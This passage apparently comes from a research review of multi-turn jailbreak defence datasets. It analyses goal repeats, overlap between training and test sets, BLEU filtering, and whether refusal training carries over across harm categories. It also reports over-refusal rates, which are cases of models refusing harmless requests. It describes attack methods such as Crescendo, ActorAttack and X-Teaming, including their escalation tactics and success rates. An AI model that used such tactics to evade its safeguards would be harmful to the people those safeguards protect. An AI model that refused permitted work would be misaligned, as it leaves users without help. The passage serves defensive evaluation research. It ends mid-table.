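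On the other hand, a model has to recognise a harmful goal however the conversation approaches it. Seeing thirty different routes to the same goal may help the model learn what to refuse, because the goal is the main thing they share. The SafeMTData result described earlier, in which a model learned to refuse one attack but not another on the same goals, gives this some support. More dialogues with other tactics would probably have helped there more than new goals.

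However, more dialogues per goal don't necessarily add many new tactics. MultiBreak has about four dialogues for each distinct goal, and Song and colleagues sorted all the dialogues into seven groups of tactics. Two groups, gradual escalation and role-play or invented scenes, account for 91% of the dialogues. The groups are broad, so dialogues in the same group can still differ a good deal. Even so, a team that generates more dialogues with the same attacker will probably get mostly the tactics that attacker already uses most often.

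Accidental repeats are a poor way to get many dialogues per goal. They give extra dialogues only to the goals that a language model happened to write several times, which are probably the most obvious ones and the least likely to need them. A team that wants ten dialogues per goal can make ten for every goal. It therefore makes sense to remove the repeats first and then decide how many dialogues each goal should have.

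Teams should remove repeats cautiously, though. A repeat left on a training list wastes a few dialogues, but if the program deletes a goal that only looked like a repeat, the model may get no training on that harm, a considerable loss in a category with four or five goals. For training, a threshold near 0.9 is probably safer than 0.7, provided someone also reads the less certain pairs.

A team could also keep every wording and limit the number of dialogues per group. In the invented case, it would put the 20 refund entries in one group, pick three at random and make one dialogue from each. The refund goal would then get three dialogues, like any other goal, and the team would lose less if the program had grouped some entries by mistake. The team would still need to choose a threshold, but the choice would matter less.

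None of the papers discussed here directly tests what repeats do in multi-turn training data, either by training the same model on a set with and without its repeats or by changing the number of goals while keeping the number of dialogues fixed. Ren and colleagues' comparison of 500 and 1,680 dialogues comes closest, but the number of goals in the smaller set is unknown. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train both have about three dialogues per goal, so comparing them can't show the effect of having more or fewer dialogues per goal.

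A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether the range of goals matters more than repeated attempts at each one. A team could use one attacker and one judge to make three sets of 1,800 dialogues: one dialogue for each of 1,800 goals, three for each of 600, and thirty for each of 60. It would fine-tune a copy of the same model on each set, then test each copy on goals that appear in none of the sets, using both the training attack and an unfamiliar one. If the range of goals matters most, the 1,800-goal set should do best on the new goals. If seeing thirty approaches to a goal teaches the model to recognize new tactics, the 60-goal set should do best against the unfamiliar attack. The team would need to repeat the experiment with several random draws of goals, because results from only 60 goals could depend heavily on which ones were drawn.

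## Do the training goals reappear in the tests?

After safety fine-tuning, researchers attack the model with a second list of harmful goals and measure how often the attacks succeed (the attack success rate, or ASR). If some of those test goals, or close paraphrases of them, were also in the training set, the two lists have test overlap. A low ASR is then weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it was trained on part of the test.

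How much less depends on how closely the goals match. Take a harmless test request, "Write a letter asking my landlord to repair the broken heating", and imagine that a model ought to refuse it. A training list could overlap with it to four different degrees:

| Degree of overlap | What the training list contains | What a low ASR would still show |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | the identical request | the model resists new conversations about a harm it has practised on |
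| Paraphrase | "Ask the owner of my flat, in writing, to get the radiators working again" | almost the same |
| Same narrow topic | "Write a letter asking my landlord to return the deposit" | the model extends its refusals to new requests on a familiar topic |
| Same taxonomy | other requests under "housing", such as one about a noisy neighbour | the model handles new topics in a familiar category |

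In a single-message test, reusing a training goal word for word is worse than paraphrasing it, because the model may only be responding to familiar wording. In multi-turn training the difference nearly disappears, because the attacker writes a new conversation each time, whichever wording it starts from. A good score on goals used in training is therefore still useful to a developer who mainly wants to block a fixed list of harms, but it doesn't show how the model handles harms outside that list.

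When the training and test goals share a topic, such as harmful letters involving a landlord, a good score has two possible explanations. The model may have learned what makes the letters harmful, or it may now refuse any request that mentions a landlord. Only a test that includes harmless questions on the same topic can distinguish between the two. Training and test goals drawn from the same taxonomy may also have no requests in common but still omit the same harms. If the taxonomy has no category for a harm, it will probably be missing from both sets, and the score won't show how the model handles it.

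A single overall score hides the effect of overlap. If a share o of the test goals was in the training set, the measured rate is

ASR = o·a + (1 − o)·b,

where a is the rate on the practised goals and b is the rate on the others. With o = 40%, a = 5% and b = 30%, the paper would report an ASR of 20%, although attacks with new goals succeed 30% of the time.

### The filter behind SafeMTData

Lu and colleagues write that SafeMTData was "carefully filtered" to keep HarmBench's goals out of it, and Ren and colleagues say something similar about the circuit-breaker requests from which they drew their 600 goals. Neither paper explains how the filter worked. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* describes a filter that removed every sample with a BLEU score above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard goals. The later papers are probably referring to this filter rather than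 one of their own.

BLEU is a measure of shared wording that researchers developed for checking machine translations. In its usual form, it is

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of single words in the training request that also occur in the test request, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on up to four. B is a penalty that applies when the training request is shorter than the test request. Against the letter about the broken heating, three training requests would score as follows:

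| Training request | Same request? | p₁ to p₄ | BLEU | Filter at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a letter asking my landlord to fix the broken heating" | yes | 10/11, 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 | 0.70 | deletes it |
| "Ask the owner of my flat, in writing, to get the radiators working again" | yes | 3/14, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | keeps it |
| "Write a letter asking my landlord to return the deposit" | no | 8/10, 6/9, 5/8, 4/7 | 0.60 | deletes it |

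The radiator request means the same thing as the test request, but they share only the words "the", "my" and "to", and no two-word sequence. Its score is therefore zero, and lowering the threshold wouldn't help. Embedding similarity would probably catch the paraphrase, but it might also flag the deposit letter.

Harmful goals often begin with the same few words, so a cut-off of 0.3 can delete a different request because of its opening, as the deposit letter shows. For another training set, which covers requests to operate software tools, the circuit-breaker researchers used an even stricter cut-off of 0.1 against their own test. That removes more near-copies, but also more requests that share wording with the test and ask for something different, and it still misses paraphrases with entirely different wording.

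The circuit-breaker team's filter also checked against only HarmBench's 200 standard goals. Lu and colleagues report how often their trained models comply with plain HarmBench requests, and the percentages are all consistent with a test of 240 goals. If the test did have 240, at least 40 were not standard goals. They were probably contextual goals, which come with a passage of background text. A list of short requests is unlikely to contain copies of such long, specific goals, but it could well contain a short request on the same topic.

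HarmBench bans tuning on its test goals and on goals with the same meaning, but a BLEU filter compares wording, so it can't enforce the second part of the ban. SafeMTData should therefore contain no near-copies of the standard goals, but nothing in the papers rules out paraphrases. SafeMTData's goals and the standard ones almost certainly overlap in topic, since both cover a wide range of familiar harms.

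The choice of tests also leaves open whether the training goals reappear in them. Lu and colleagues attack their models with three methods: Red Queen, Crescendo (which escalates its requests gradually), and the one from Ren and colleagues. The Red Queen test fills that method's templates with HarmBench goals, and Ren and colleagues also built their attacks on HarmBench, so these two tests aren't independent. A paraphrase of a HarmBench goal in the training set would lower the ASR in both. Readers would have learned more about overlap from a new list of goals than from another attack.

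### MTSA and its test on AdvBench

Guo and colleagues tested MTSA's attacker on 200 goals sampled from AdvBench, one of the five sources of MTSA's training goals. They tested the trained models on CoSafe and on 200 items from BeaverTails, neither of which is among those sources.

MTSA's defence test seems to have used the AdvBench goals as well. In that test, before any safety training, MTSA's strongest attacker succeeds 74.5% of the time against Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, and 50.5% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both figures are identical to those in the AdvBench test of the attacker, which would be unlikely if the goals were different.

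Of AdvBench's 520 goals, 317 are in the training pool. Guo and colleagues don't mention excluding these from the test. If they drew the 200 test goals at random from the whole list, about

200 × 317/520 ≈ 122

came from the pool. Training probably used only about 64% of the pool, so the model had practised on about 78 of the 200 test goals, or 39%, word for word.

The one way to avoid this is to draw the 200 test goals from the 203 AdvBench goals outside the pool. But the researchers had rejected those goals as poor or repeated. Each rejected repeat has a near-duplicate among the goals they kept, so a test made from the rejects would replace identical sentences with paraphrases. As explained above, that change makes little difference in multi-turn training.

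How much could the overlap have improved the result? After three rounds of training, the ASR against Zephyr had fallen from 74.5% to 23.5%. In the most pessimistic case, attacks never succeed on the practised goals, and all the remaining successes are on the other 61%. The ASR on unpractised goals would then be

23.5% / 0.61 ≈ 39%,

which is still only about half of the original rate. Counting paraphrases as practised goals would raise this ceiling. So overlap may have made MTSA look considerably better than it is, but exact copies alone can't explain the whole improvement.

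The attacker trained on the same pool of goals, which complicates the comparison with other attacks. MTSA's attacker averages 63.9% on AdvBench across six models, against 53.4% for Red Queen, the best of the rival methods. Some of that lead may come from earlier training on many of the test goals. The attacker's first training examples also came from a prompt whose printed example is about bomb-making. AdvBench has 24 goals on that topic, and a random sample of 200 AdvBench goals would contain about nine of them.

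BeaverTails and CoSafe come from other sources, so they allow a rough check. If overlap matters a great deal, MTSA should lower the ASR more on AdvBench than on these two tests. One test may be easier to improve on than another, so the table also includes two rival training methods, HARM and MART, for comparison. It shows how far each method lowered the rate of harmful answers after three rounds, relative to the untrained model.

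| Model | Training method | MTSA's attack, probably on AdvBench goals | BeaverTails | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | HARM | −30% | −29% | −35% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | MART | −35% | −37% | −35% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | MTSA | −68% | −53% | −54% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | HARM | −23% | −22% | −38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MART | −28% | −30% | −42% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MTSA | −52% | −52% | −61% |

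The Zephyr results look as they would if the goals overlapped. HARM and MART improve all three scores by similar proportions, while MTSA improves the AdvBench score clearly more than the other two. MTSA had also trained against earlier versions of this attacker, which might explain the difference even if no goals overlapped. However, its gains were about as large against two attacks it hadn't trained on, the one from Ren and colleagues (71%) and Red Queen (66%). Guo and colleagues call these attacks "out-of-domain", but the starting rates again match those of the AdvBench test, so only the tactics seem to have been new.

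Llama 2 doesn't show this pattern. MTSA's gain on AdvBench equals its gain on BeaverTails and is smaller than its gain on CoSafe. A strong effect of overlap should appear in both models. With 200 test goals and an ASR near 24%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and BeaverTails is a different kind of test because it consists of single questions. Six rows are too few to settle the question, but the Llama 2 results are evidence against overlap accounting for most of MTSA's success.

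### The *Gray Zone* set and XGuard-Train

*Into the Gray Zone* uses all 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench both to build its training set and to score its attack. This overlap is fine for measuring the attack on finished models, since they never saw the training set. But unless some goals are held out of the training set, JailbreakBench is not an independent test of the fine-tuned model, because the model has trained on every goal in it.

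If a team trained on the *Gray Zone* conversations and then used AdvBench as an independent test, up to 18 of its training goals would also appear in that test, because JailbreakBench borrowed from AdvBench.

XGuard-Train and HarmBench, which Rahman and colleagues use for testing, have no known source in common, so they are unlikely to share whole sentences. But some of the 10,000 training goals probably match some of the 159 test goals in meaning, since both lists include fraud, hacking and harassment. It is not known how many test goals this affects. Comparing every pair would require about 1.6 million similarity scores, which a computer can calculate in minutes, and a few hours of reading.

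The evidence on the four training sets therefore differs in strength:

| Training set | Source of test goals | Overlap that the sources show | Overlap that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMTData, also used for X-Boundary | HarmBench | none; a filter removed near-copies of the standard goals | paraphrases, and requests on the same topics |
| MTSA | AdvBench | a shared source, with about 78 identical goals expected from random draws | many more paraphrases |
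| MTSA | BeaverTails and CoSafe | none | paraphrases |
| *Gray Zone* set | JailbreakBench, for the attack | the same 100 goals | all goals in any JailbreakBench test of the trained model |
| XGuard-Train | HarmBench | none | paraphrases, and requests on the same topics |

### When one data set supplies both sides

Overlap can also arise within a single data set. During training, researchers usually set some examples aside for validation, which means checking the model's progress and choosing settings. If they divide the dialogues at random, two dialogues about the same goal can land on opposite sides. With m dialogues per goal and a share v of all dialogues in the validation set, the chance that a validation dialogue shares its goal with at least one training dialogue is about

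1 − v^(m−1).

For a validation set of 10%, this gives:

| Dialogues per goal | Validation dialogues whose goal is also in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 99% |
| 9 | almost 100% |

SafeMTData and XGuard-Train have about three dialogues per goal, so a random split of either would leave hardly any new goals for validation. Testing a model on the dialogues left out of its training has the same problem. Rahman and colleagues trained on about 14,000 of XGuard-Train's 30,695 dialogues. If they picked these at random, and each goal has three dialogues, about 70% of the unused dialogues share a goal with the training set.

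A validation set like this can lead a team to choose poor settings. Longer training on the same goals will keep improving the validation score, even after the model has stopped getting better at refusing new ones. Lu and colleagues used a validation set to decide how many harmless prompts to add to their training data, trying sizes from 0 to 500 in steps of 50. The best size ranged from 50 for one model to 500 for another. If a validation set shares its goals or source with the training data, settings chosen this way may work better on similar data than in real use.

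Putting all the dialogues for one goal in the same set, either training or test, prevents most of the overlap. This is easy if each dialogue has a goal number. Near-duplicate goals also have to stay together, or splitting a list as repetitive as AdvBench would still leave many paraphrases in both sets.

Even then, the conversations may not be independent. The attacker in *Into the Gray Zone* stores its successful conversations and uses the most similar ones as examples when it starts on a new goal. If one run of this attacker produced both the training and test conversations, a training conversation could have been an example for a test conversation about a different goal. Running the attacker separately for each set, with separate memories, would prevent this, but each run would have fewer successful conversations to use as examples.

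### A measured effect of shared sources

The clearest measurement in these papers is of over-refusal. To reduce it, Lu and colleagues added harmless but risky-sounding prompts to the training data. They took these from OR-Bench-80K, the large pool of prompts behind the OR-Bench over-refusal test, and filtered out any that would contaminate the test. If the filter worked, none of the test prompts appeared in the training data, although both sets came from the same source.

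They then measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, PHTest, XSTest and OKTest. Language models wrote the prompts in the first two tests, and people wrote those in the other two. The table gives the over-refusal rates before and after they added the harmless prompts.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (same source) | 34.0% → 6.3% | 36.0% → 11.7% | 55.0% → 12.7% |
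| PHTest | 43.7% → 25.0% | 52.0% → 35.3% | 50.0% → 38.7% |
| XSTest | 20.4% → 18.0% | 23.6% → 14.0% | 45.2% → 35.6% |
| OKTest | 26.0% → 28.3% | 27.7% → 18.0% | 32.3% → 25.7% |

Over-refusal in Qwen2.5-7B fell by 81% on OR-Bench but worsened slightly on OKTest, so a team that used only OR-Bench would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. Lu and colleagues chose 100 harmless prompts for this model, so if they used the same number here, the drop on OR-Bench took only 100 prompts.

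They suggest that the added harmless prompts help more on OR-Bench and PHTest than on the hand-written tests because language models wrote the prompts in both. This can't be the whole explanation, because PHTest improved much less than OR-Bench. In an earlier step, adding multi-turn attack data had raised over-refusal on Qwen2.5-7B by 27 percentage points on OR-Bench and 29 on PHTest, so PHTest doesn't react less to training in general. The harmless prompts then reversed the whole rise on OR-Bench but only 64% of it on PHTest. Results were similar on Llama-3-8B, and on Mistral-7B the prompts reversed only 42% of the rise on PHTest. Whether the added prompts come from the same pool as the test seems to matter more than whether a language model wrote them.

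This result comes from harmless prompts, and the size of the effect may not carry over to harmful goals. Over-refusal often depends on superficial features such as a sensitive word, which a model can learn from a few examples in the right style. The result still shows that removing copies isn't enough. The effect should be weaker for SafeMTData and HarmBench, whose goals don't come from the same pool, and stronger for a team that splits one model-written list into training and test halves.

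### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to leave the data unchanged, label each test goal as practised, paraphrased or new, and report the ASR for each group. For MTSA, this would mean sorting 200 test goals, perhaps a day's work, with no further training. The group of new goals may be small, which would make its ASR less certain.

Removing overlapping goals before training makes the test result more reliable, but it gives the model less practice on harms that the test's makers considered important. Leaving AdvBench out of MTSA's pool would have removed 15% of the goals. A developer can avoid some of this loss by training twice, once without the overlapping goals to get an uncontaminated score and once with all the goals for release, but the score then comes from a slightly different model than the one people use.

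Splitting a small list by goal makes the test very imprecise. If a team trains on 80 of JailbreakBench's 100 goals and tests on the other 20, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The team could instead divide the list into five groups of 20 and train five models, each on four groups, then test each model on the group it didn't see. Every goal would then be tested once, and the combined score would be based on all 100. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData took Lu and colleagues about 40 minutes on one GPU, so five runs would take less than three and a half hours. Generating and judging the attacks would probably cost more than the training.

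Holding out whole categories is a stricter test. A team might train on every category except fraud and then test only on fraud, which also removes most overlap of topic. But many goals fit more than one category, so the team has to search the training categories for fraud under another name, such as a phishing goal under "cybercrime". The test then measures how the model handles a kind of harm that was absent from its training, which is harder than the situation a developer expects if the final training set covers every category.

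None of these steps helps if the test goals have already influenced the people or models that wrote the training goals, which is likely with public lists such as HarmBench and AdvBench. An undisclosed test avoids this, because nobody can copy, paraphrase or filter against a list they haven't seen.

But outsiders can't check a hidden test for repeats, vague goals or missing harms, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Researchers discovered AdvBench's repeats only because they could read the list. A hidden test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a company's model through its own servers shows the company the attack messages. The organisers would have to replace goals regularly, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. Developers also couldn't measure the overlap between their training goals and the test themselves. They would have to send their goals to the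 organisers, who could compare the two lists and publish only the number of matches.

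## Does training on some harms protect against others?

Every seed list omits some harms. Whether a trained model resists an attack that pursues an omitted harm depends on what it learned from the harms on the list. It might learn from these examples to refuse harmful requests in general. Or it might learn to refuse only the topics it was trained on, so that a model trained on fraud refuses fraud but gives dangerous medical advice as readily as before.

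Suppose a team drops the medical goals from its list and trains a model on everything else. If training teaches a general habit, attacks with medical goals should then succeed about as rarely as if the list had included them. If it teaches single topics, they should succeed about as often as before training. Category transfer means a gain in safety on a harm category that was absent from the training goals. A simple measure of it is

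T = (h₀ − h₁) / (h₀ − h₂),

where h₀ is the rate of harmful answers in that category before safety training, h₁ is the rate after training without the category, and h₂ is the rate after training that includes it. T is close to 1 if the model learned a general habit and close to 0 if it learned separate topics. With invented rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, T is 0.5.

*Jailbroken* (2023) gave an early version of the more pessimistic view, that safety training covers less than a model can do. A model picks up some skill in nearly every subject during pretraining, but its safety examples cover far fewer subjects, so it can fulfil some harmful requests that it never learned to refuse. This argument leaves the size of the gaps open, because refusal might generalize well beyond the safety examples.

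### Models trained on one kind of harm

The most direct test is to train a model on one category of harm and test it on the others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with the open model Mistral 7B in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They first trained it to follow ordinary instructions, without any safety examples. It then gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 HarmBench requests.

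They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary requests and half harmful requests with safe replies. The harmful requests for the "broad" copies covered all the usual categories, while the 500 for each "narrow" copy were either all about harassment or all about illegal activities. The training requests came from a separate red-teaming set, so overlap with the test set is a less likely explanation for the results.

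The training data for each narrow copy was meant to exclude one category. The harassment data was meant to exclude chemical and biological harm, and the illegal activities data was meant to exclude misinformation. Two language models, Claude and Gemini, checked whether any of the 700 candidate requests for each narrow set fell into the excluded category. They found two such requests among the harassment candidates, which the researchers removed, and none among the illegal activities candidates.

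The researchers made every version four times, using the same requests but basing the refusals on a different written statement of ethical principles each time. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers across the four, with the excluded categories in bold.

| Test category | Goals | Before safety training | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal activities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
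| Chemical/biological | 42 | 98% | 10% | **39%** | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
| Harassment | 21 | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| General harm | 18 | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 91% | 9% | 27% | **20%** |
| Overall | 240 | 92% | 9% | 25% | 13% |

Training on harassment alone reduced harmful answers about chemical and biological harm from 98% to 39%, so T is about 0.67. T is about 0.86 for misinformation after training on illegal activities. Both values are far from what we would expect if models learned topic by topic. But the harassment-trained copies gave four times as many harmful answers about chemical and biological harm as the broadly trained copies, and that ratio may matter more to a developer than the share of the gain that carried over.

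The column for illegal activities contains an even higher value. Those copies did slightly better on chemical and biological harm than the broad copies, which would make T about 1. This isn't a fair test of transfer, though, because the researchers screened the illegal requests only for misinformation. One item they print from their chemical and biological test is about where to buy party drugs, and the illegal training examples could easily have included a similar request.

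These results probably overstate the transfer that a multi-turn training set would produce. The model started with no refusals, so almost any safety examples would have improved it a great deal. Developers usually apply multi-turn training to chat models that already refuse most plain requests, to close the remaining gaps. The test requests were also single, undisguised messages. And a harm rate can fall because a model has become less willing to answer anything on a sensitive topic, although the 500 ordinary examples in each training set make a blanket refusal less likely.

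The text of the refusals also mattered. After training on the same 500 harassment requests, the rate of harmful answers on misinformation was 9.3% when the refusals appealed to virtues such as honesty, and 51.9% when they appealed to the assistant's duty to serve and obey humans. For chemical and biological harm, the four rates were closer together, between 31.9% and 44.3%. A team that compares two seed lists therefore has to use the same style of refusal for both, or it may attribute an effect of the refusals to the goals.

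Del Pinal and colleagues propose that the transfer occurs because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its first training, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to act as one of them. If 500 refusals about harassment make it act as a conscientious character, it will refuse other things too. To test this, they asked the models whether they would endorse various statements about ethics. The copy trained on harassment refusals that appealed to moral duties endorsed 96% of the positions typical of duty-based ethics, while the copy trained on harassment refusals that appealed to consequences endorsed 32%. The model had endorsed 63% before safety training. The refusals therefore affected answers to questions unrelated to harassment, which is hard to explain if the model learned only about that topic.

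An earlier test, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, was less encouraging. The researchers split their training data into six categories of harm, trained one model on each, and attacked every model with goals from all six, averaging the results over six attack methods. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category, and the researchers concluded that robustness "largely depends on the closeness" of the training data to the test data. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against more of the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

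The circuit breaker test differs from the one on Mistral in ways that could explain the weaker transfer. Circuit breakers change the model's internal representations instead of teaching it to refuse, so what it learns may stay closer to the content of the harmful answers. The test also used strong attacks instead of plain requests. If the broad categories had more training examples than the narrow ones, that could partly explain why they gave more protection.

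Still, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the Mistral experiment, too, training on illegal activities carried over more widely than training on harassment. The harassment-trained copies did worst on chemical and biological harm and on cybercrime, which are technical subjects that have little in common with bullying. Both results are consistent with protection that extends beyond the training goals but weakens as harms become less similar to them. Category names don't measure this similarity very well. "Illegal activities" can cover theft, drugs and forgery, so a list restricted to that heading may contain more variety than a list with several narrow headings.

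*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives some further support for transfer, using a different kind of defence. The defence is meant to keep a model safe when customers fine-tune it on their own data, some of which may be harmful. A second model, deliberately trained on harmful examples, helps decide which pieces of text the safe model should learn from. In one test, the researchers left privacy violations out of the second model's training and then put harmful privacy examples into the customer's data. The method still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Examples of some harms can therefore help a program detect another, but detecting harmful text in a data set is easier than refusing a harmful request at the end of a misleading conversation.

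### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for the cause of transfer in a model's internal activity. Training on any category of harm would strengthen refusal for all the others if one mechanism handled them all, but it would rarely transfer if each topic had its own mechanism.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as vectors of numbers, and researchers often find that some property of the text, such as whether the model is about to refuse, corresponds to a direction in that space. They can remove a direction r of length 1 from a vector h by calculating

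h′ = h − (h·r) r,

and then see how the model's answers change. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports this test on OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model. Removing the refusal direction at one layer did not put an end to refusals. It changed the decision on about half the requests, and in both directions. The model refused 33 requests that it had previously answered, and it stopped refusing 17 others, although all 17 of the new answers began by agreeing and then steered away from the request.

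The same researchers removed a second direction, linked to the model's judgement of whether a request is harmful. This time the model refused 12 requests it had previously answered, and answered none it had previously refused. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the judgement affects refusal, because the second direction may only lie near the mechanism that controls refusal. A test at one layer of one model can't show how refusal works in general, but this one is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a single switch controls it.

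Recognising harm and refusing it may be partly separate abilities. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on protecting models that write code, bases this distinction on earlier work in which models retained information about safety internally even while writing harmful answers.

If that is right, a model may fail on a left-out category because it recognises the harm but doesn't connect it with refusing, and examples from other categories might be enough to teach that connection. If it fails because it doesn't recognise the harm at all, refusals about fraud or hacking will do little good. We should therefore expect more transfer to blatant harms, such as building a weapon, than to harms that look like ordinary help, such as plausible but wrong advice about a medicine, though none of these studies tests this directly. Multi-turn attacks make harms in every category harder to recognise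 because they spread the signs over several messages.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examines how models write harmful answers rather than how they decide to refuse. The paper's full title describes this mechanism as "shared across harm types". The researchers use AdvBench goals to help choose which parts of a model to disable, or prune, and then measure whether it can still produce harmful answers. To test transfer, they choose the parts using goals from one harm category and measure the effect on another. A language model assigns each goal to one or more categories, and the researchers then check by hand that no goals from the test category remain in the pruning set. They also remove any test goals that belong to the pruning category.

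This separation is stricter than in the Mistral experiment, which screened only the training side. The researchers require at least 50 AdvBench goals for each comparison because pruning with fewer often damages the model's other abilities. If those 50 are as repetitive as the full list, they amount to only about 12 to 20 distinct goals, depending on which of the two published counts of AdvBench's repeats is used. Successful transfer from so few goals would be more striking. But a shared mechanism for writing harmful answers mainly helps defences that act on it, as circuit breakers try to. Fine-tuning on refusals could leave that mechanism intact and change only how often the model uses it.

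The circuit-breaker paper also tests a method that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier is trained to monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and to stop the answer when the activity looks harmful. Even a linear classifier, which draws a single flat boundary between harmful and harmless activity, reduced the average attack success rate over five settings from 80.6% to 19.0% on Mistral and from 32.6% to 9.0% on Llama 3. Harmful answers on many topics therefore seem to have something in common that a very simple classifier can detect. However, the classifier was trained on examples from a wide range of categories, and the attackers didn't try to evade it. Retraining it without the fraud examples and testing it on fraud would measure transfer with little compute.

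### Where two defences still fail

For multi-turn attacks, there is so far only indirect evidence on whether training on some harm categories protects against others. Song and colleagues ran MultiBreak against two defences, X-Boundary and NBF-LLM. X-Boundary's training data includes the SafeMTData dialogues. NBF-LLM, from 2025, also works with closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change. The table shows the attack success rate with one attempt per dialogue.

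| Model | No added defence | X-Boundary | NBF-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.0% | not possible | 19.4% |

Both defences prevent most of the attacks, but how well they work varies by category. Attacks still succeed most often in regulated advice (mainly medical, legal and financial), adult content and harmful speech, and least often in weapons, fraud and cyber intrusion. Song and colleagues call this measure the jailbreak proportion. They presumably mean the success rate within each category, since adult content makes up only 2.3% of MultiBreak and could hardly rank so high by number of successes.

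Cyber intrusion changed the most. Without added defences, cyber intrusion and high-risk medical or financial advice were both among the five narrow categories with the highest attack success rates, each at least 79% when averaged over five models. With the defences, cyber intrusion moved to the safest group, while advice stayed in the most vulnerable one. A difference in initial vulnerability can't easily explain this.

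An imbalance in the training goals could explain this pattern. Older benchmarks contain many goals about hacking and few about unsafe medical guidance. If the goal lists used to train these defences have the same imbalance, the models were trained to refuse hacking requests far more often than requests for unsafe medical guidance. The pattern would then suggest that training on hacking and weapons does not carry over well to medical and legal advice.

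However, Song and colleagues don't report the number of training goals per category alongside these results, so readers can't tell whether the weak categories are the ones that had fewer training goals. Other explanations also fit the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that X-Boundary also trains on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, to keep the model helpful. A request for medical advice in a MultiBreak dialogue may closely resemble one of these questions. The training would then keep the model answering such requests, even if the seed list contained many medical goals. Fewer harmless questions resemble requests for hacking tools, so a model can refuse those requests without becoming much less helpful.

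The judges are another possible cause. Song and colleagues compared judges on answers from a small DeepSeek model and found far lower agreement on legal advice (22%) than on financial theft. The 22% is apparently the share of answers flagged by a GPT judge that the classifier Qwen3Guard also flagged. Qwen3Guard was generally stricter, counting 73.5% of this model's answers across the whole benchmark as harmful, compared with 26.6% for GPT-4o-mini, yet it passed most of the legal answers that the GPT judge had flagged. The two judges seem to use different criteria for harmful legal advice, so a defence could look weak or strong in this category depending on which of them scores it.

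This doubt applies less to the overall figures for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard probably judged the defence test, because the undefended rates are identical to those in another test where Song and colleagues name it as the judge. It agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of the answers they checked from Llama 3.1 8B, and it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 60% for the DeepSeek model. So judging errors probably don't account for the fall from 62.1% to 18.1%, but they may still affect the ranking of categories, because each category's rate depends on fewer answers.

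Both defences are also weakest on the same categories, although they work differently. They may have been trained on similar lists, or those categories may be difficult for any defence because people disagree about which advice or speech is acceptable.

As a first check, a team could sort the training goals into MultiBreak's nine broad categories and compare the number of goals in each category with the fall in its attack success rate. With only nine points, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or higher to stand out clearly from chance, and the topics with the most goals could also be the easiest to defend. Replacing some hacking goals in the training set with a few hundred medical goals and retraining the model would give better evidence. If attacks seeking medical advice then succeeded far less often while the model still answered harmless medical questions, the original weakness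 was largely due to a gap in coverage.

### When the goals stay the same and the attack changes

A model can also fail on harms covered by its training data. In the clearest example, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, whose dialogues were generated with ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded against the resulting model on 21.4% of the HarmBench goals, while X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%. If the model had simply learned which topics to refuse, it should have refused the same goals under either attack.

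The model may have learned to recognise how ActorAttack leads a conversation, but it must have learned more than that, because training on SafeMTData also cut the success rate of a third attack, Crescendo, from 60.0% to 12.0% of the goals. Like ActorAttack, Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, so protection may spread between similar tactics, as it seems to between similar harms. The Crescendo figures need some caution, though. Rahman and colleagues note that Crescendo's code isn't public, so they probably took the figures from an earlier paper, which would have used a different training run.

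Conversation length also made a large difference. Against the SafeMTData model, X-Teaming succeeded on 19.5% of goals when it could send two messages and on 92.7% when it could send eight. The set was small, apparently 41 goals, but the gap is far too large to be chance. For most of these goals, the model gave only safe answers in a short conversation but not in a longer one, so the seed goal alone can't explain the failure.

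A model might refuse plain requests in a category that its training left out but still comply when someone works toward the same harm over eight messages, which complicates any claim that protection transfers between categories. The Mistral experiment can't rule this out because it used no attacks. A low success rate for one attack doesn't show that a category is safe either, since a newer attack might succeed with a different method.

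### Does XGuard-Train show that more goals help?

XGuard-Train has many more goals than SafeMTData, and models trained on it generally resist multi-turn attacks better. Rahman and colleagues report 28.3% better resistance from a subset of about 14,000 dialogues. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Tulu, a general instruction set, either alone or mixed with one of the two safety sets. These are the attack success rates from their results table:

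| Model | Training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 62.3% |
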